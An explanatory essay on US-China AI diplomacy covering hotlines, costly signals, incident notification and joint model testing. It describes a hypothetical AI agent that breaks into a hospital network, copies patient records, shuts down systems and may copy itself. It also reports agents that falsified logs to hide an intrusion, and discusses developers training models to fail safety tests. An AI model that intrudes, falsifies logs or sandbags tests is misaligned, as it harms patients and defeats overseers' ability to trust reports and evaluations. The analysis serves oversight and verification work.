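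Preparation might still come too late. If verification tools take five years to build and the chance of a crisis is 10% a year, there is a 41% chance that a crisis comes first, even if work starts today. Simpler preparations, such as training inspectors, agreeing on a way to count chips and drafting a text, could be finished sooner. The institutions also need time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the most advanced AI, and that several American agencies are competing for the role. It expects the process to take at least one to two years and not to lead to a single arms control treaty.

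A crisis can also end negotiations. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris where the leaders were to discuss a test ban, and the summit collapsed. If an AI disaster began with a rival's model, or each side suspected the other of causing it, the two governments might become less willing to admit inspectors.

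## Trust without inspection: hotlines, notifications and shared testing

The United States and China have not agreed to inspect each other's AI, and there is no public sign that they are negotiating inspections. Since May 2026 they have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Without inspections, each government has to rely largely on what it believes about the other.

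### Trust and assurance

Trust between states is a belief about the other side's motives. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats a state as trustworthy if it would rather return another's cooperation than exploit it. Assurance is confidence that the other side will keep its word whatever its motives. It can come from evidence, such as an inspector's count of chips, or from the other side's interests. A bank that can seize a borrower's house doesn't need to trust the borrower. The threat of sabotage discussed earlier is meant to give this second kind of assurance.

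A state needs more trust in its rival when betrayal would do it more harm. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side and a race was worth 1. Suppose a trustworthy state values racing alone at only 2 and being left behind at 0. If it believes with probability *t* that its rival is also trustworthy and will hold back, holding back is worth 3*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. Holding back is better once *t* exceeds one half. If being left behind would be a disaster worth −4, *t* has to exceed 5/6, about 83%.

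### Costly signals

Promises do little to raise *t*, because an untrustworthy state would make the same ones. Kydd argues that a gesture builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making it. In the example, an untrustworthy state values racing alone at 4, so it gains 3 if it fools its rival into holding back (4 instead of 1). A trustworthy state gains only 2 from being believed (3 instead of 1). A useful gesture must therefore lower the untrustworthy state's payoff by more than 3 and the trustworthy state's by less than 2. Spending money for show wouldn't work, because it costs both the same.

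A country can build trust by giving up something that is mainly useful for attack. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to force river crossings. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those units. Kydd counts the cuts among the signals that persuaded Western leaders Soviet aims had changed.

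A signal also has to be visible. If a government halts its largest training run at great expense, a rival that can't see what the chips are doing has no reason to change its mind. Switching off a large, known data centre would be more convincing, because satellites could detect it cooling and a state that was racing would lose more from idle chips than one that wasn't. The rival would still wonder whether the state had hidden chips elsewhere.

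### What confidence-building measures can do

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting or verifying anything. Lonergan traces them to the Cuban missile crisis in an analysis of the US-China talks (War on the Rocks, 2026). Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 2013 the two countries extended a related channel to computer incidents, and on 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

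The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to use agreed signals. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

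The agreement didn't limit the size of either navy. Serious incidents became less common, although relations were also improving for other reasons in the early 1970s. The agreement also had gaps. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

It needed no inspectors, because a captain can see a gun pointing at his ship. Most promises about AI are harder to check, because a government can't see whether its rival has tested a model carefully or is keeping quiet about a laboratory accident. An AI notification system would work best for incidents that cross a border, since the affected country would learn of some of them anyway and could notice that no warning had come.

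War on the Rocks also says that such measures are unlikely to deter aggression, that negotiating them can become an end in itself, and that states can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. But once two states have shared expectations, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

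### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. Both sides called the talks constructive, but the White House said that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round under Joe Biden, although he and Xi Jinping made their statement on nuclear weapons that November.

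In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing to resume talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese description was broader, and neither description committed anyone to a specific step.

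In September 2026, China and the US held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade, led it. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published nearly matching texts (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text used "AI".

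Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. The next day, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, but independent tests suggest four to eight months for released models. On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

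On 10 November 2026 Bessent raised a new subject, saying he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

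Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the White House had not released its own account when the article appeared. Bessent described the understanding on human control of military decisions only afterwards, on television.

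The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue gets under way") that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. No report of the meeting appears to have followed, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), an article on the trade disputes before the summit.

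Nothing the two governments have announced limits AI development or lets either verify what the other is doing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The agreements are also weak evidence of good intentions by Kydd's standard, because a government that intended to race in secret would lose almost nothing by accepting a dialogue and a hotline.

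### What each side suspects

American officials suspect that Beijing uses talks to gain an advantage, as Seth Center says it did in Geneva. They also distrust Chinese developers. Bessent told a House committee that these developers "distill" American models, a term he called "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. An official who believes this will worry that anything shared for safety could help Chinese developers catch up.

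Many Chinese commentators see American concern about safety as part of an effort to contain China. Asia Times (2026) describes state media and commentators saying that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing the race, and predicting that it would tighten its controls further. The rule on remote access came less than four months later, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. To Beijing, the United States can seem to be talking about shared risks while trying to keep China behind.

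There is some evidence for both suspicions, but it doesn't show that either side's concern is false. Center's account comes from one participant in one meeting. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation. That was the year before the United States imposed its broad controls on AI chips, so China did not invent the concern in response to them. The American controls could serve both commercial rivalry and a real fear of Chinese military AI. A government can worry about accidents and also want to win, and its attendance at talks doesn't show which matters more to it.

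### An AI agent in a hospital network

An incident channel would be most useful when neither government knows at first what has happened. Suppose an AI agent enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, copies patient records and shuts down the system that tracks medicines. Its traffic comes through rented servers in two other countries, and its behaviour suggests an American model. It could be a test agent that escaped from an American company, a criminal's tool or an intelligence operation. The same could happen in Ohio with a Chinese model. The agent's origin would be even harder to establish if the model's weights were public, because anyone could be running it.

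**What the notice must contain.** If Washington thinks an American company's agent may be responsible, a useful notice to Beijing would include:

- when the agent was active and which servers it used;
- which model it ran on, who operated it and how sure the sender is;
- what instructions it had;
- whether it is still running or has copied itself elsewhere;
- how to stop it and repair the damage;
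- whom to call with questions, at any hour.

Washington would know little of this in the first few hours, so the channel would need to allow incomplete notices that the sender updates later. Some details would also be sensitive. The hospital needs to know which software flaw the agent used, but if American hospitals have the same flaw, the notice could help Chinese hackers attack them.

Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for when one country should warn the other about an AI incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, names an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country as a likely trigger. A warning sent only after harm would come too late for the first victims, but reporting every unauthorised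 access could make the serious cases harder to notice. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says incidents involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two countries' leaders.

A government left to decide alone would probably wait too long to send a notice. Let *p* be the probability that an agent from its own country is responsible, *c* the harm it suffers by sending a notice (embarrassment and exposed secrets), and *B* the harm an early notice prevents if the suspicion is right. Sending the notice makes sense when *p* × *B* is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 2, and an early notice would prevent 10 units of harm to the sender by averting retaliation and 40 to the hospital's patients. A government that counts only its own benefit would wait until *p* exceeds 20%, while one that also counts the patients would send the notice once *p* is above 4%.

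Agreeing on a threshold in advance would help, but the government also has to hear about the incident. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those periods start when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took nine days to do so in the Hugging Face case. Chinese officials would probably learn of the intrusion from the hospital long before the US government knew enough to notify them.

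Beijing might not believe that the attack was an accident, because a state that had attacked the hospital on purpose could make the same claim. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Kydd's principle can be applied to a single message. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. An innocent Washington would send a notice 90% of the time, and a guilty one would send a false notice 60% of the time as a cover story. Receiving a notice then lowers Beijing's estimate only to 22%. Now suppose the notice includes the means to shut the agent down at once and records that would expose any other American operations. If an innocent Washington would still send it 90% of the time but a guilty one only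 5%, Beijing's estimate falls to about 2%.

An honest notice can also be wrong. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company misled by such logs might tell its government that an agent had stopped when it had not, and Beijing would then have reason to treat the next notice as a lie. The two governments could reduce this risk by practising with invented incidents and by stating in every notice how each claim was checked. Both would also need technical staff who could judge the evidence, but trade officials have led the dialogue so far.

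### Testing together

Notices come after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", Caixin, 2026) that the governments should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would be a start, though he has not said how much either side would share.

Common methods would matter greatly to any later agreement that relied on test results. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for models with a hacking horizon above four hours. If two countries tested the same model with the two computing budgets that AISI compared, one would measure about two hours and the other about 14. Each could accuse the other of cheating although both had tested honestly. Even friendly institutes have this problem. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly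 tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 in 2024, they found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results drastically.

American and Chinese testers could begin the same way, with a model whose weights are already public. The two sides would test it separately, then compare their scores, computing budgets, numbers of attempts and rules for counting cheating. Neither would have to reveal a private model. If their results differed, they could look for the cause without the pressure of an accusation. They would also learn how much disagreement to expect from honest testers, which inspectors would need to know before calling a result suspicious.

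The main objection to sharing tests is that it can help a rival. A developer that has the questions can train its model to pass them, or to fail them if it wants the model to look harmless. A detailed test of biological knowledge might show which steps in making a weapon beginners get wrong. Elicitation methods are also valuable in themselves. Sharing the scaffolding that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting software flaws would have meant sharing much of that capability.

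This objection is strong against handing over dangerous tasks or the best elicitation tools, but weak against agreeing on how to report a score. For less sensitive tasks, testers can also withhold half of the questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 shared questions but only 50 of 100 withheld ones of equal difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the shared set, since a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the model did much better on the withheld questions, that would suggest the developer had trained it to fail the shared ones. The comparison wouldn't catch a developer that suppressed the whole skill, so testers would still need permission to train the model themselves. They already have that permission for open models, but each government would have to grant it for private ones.
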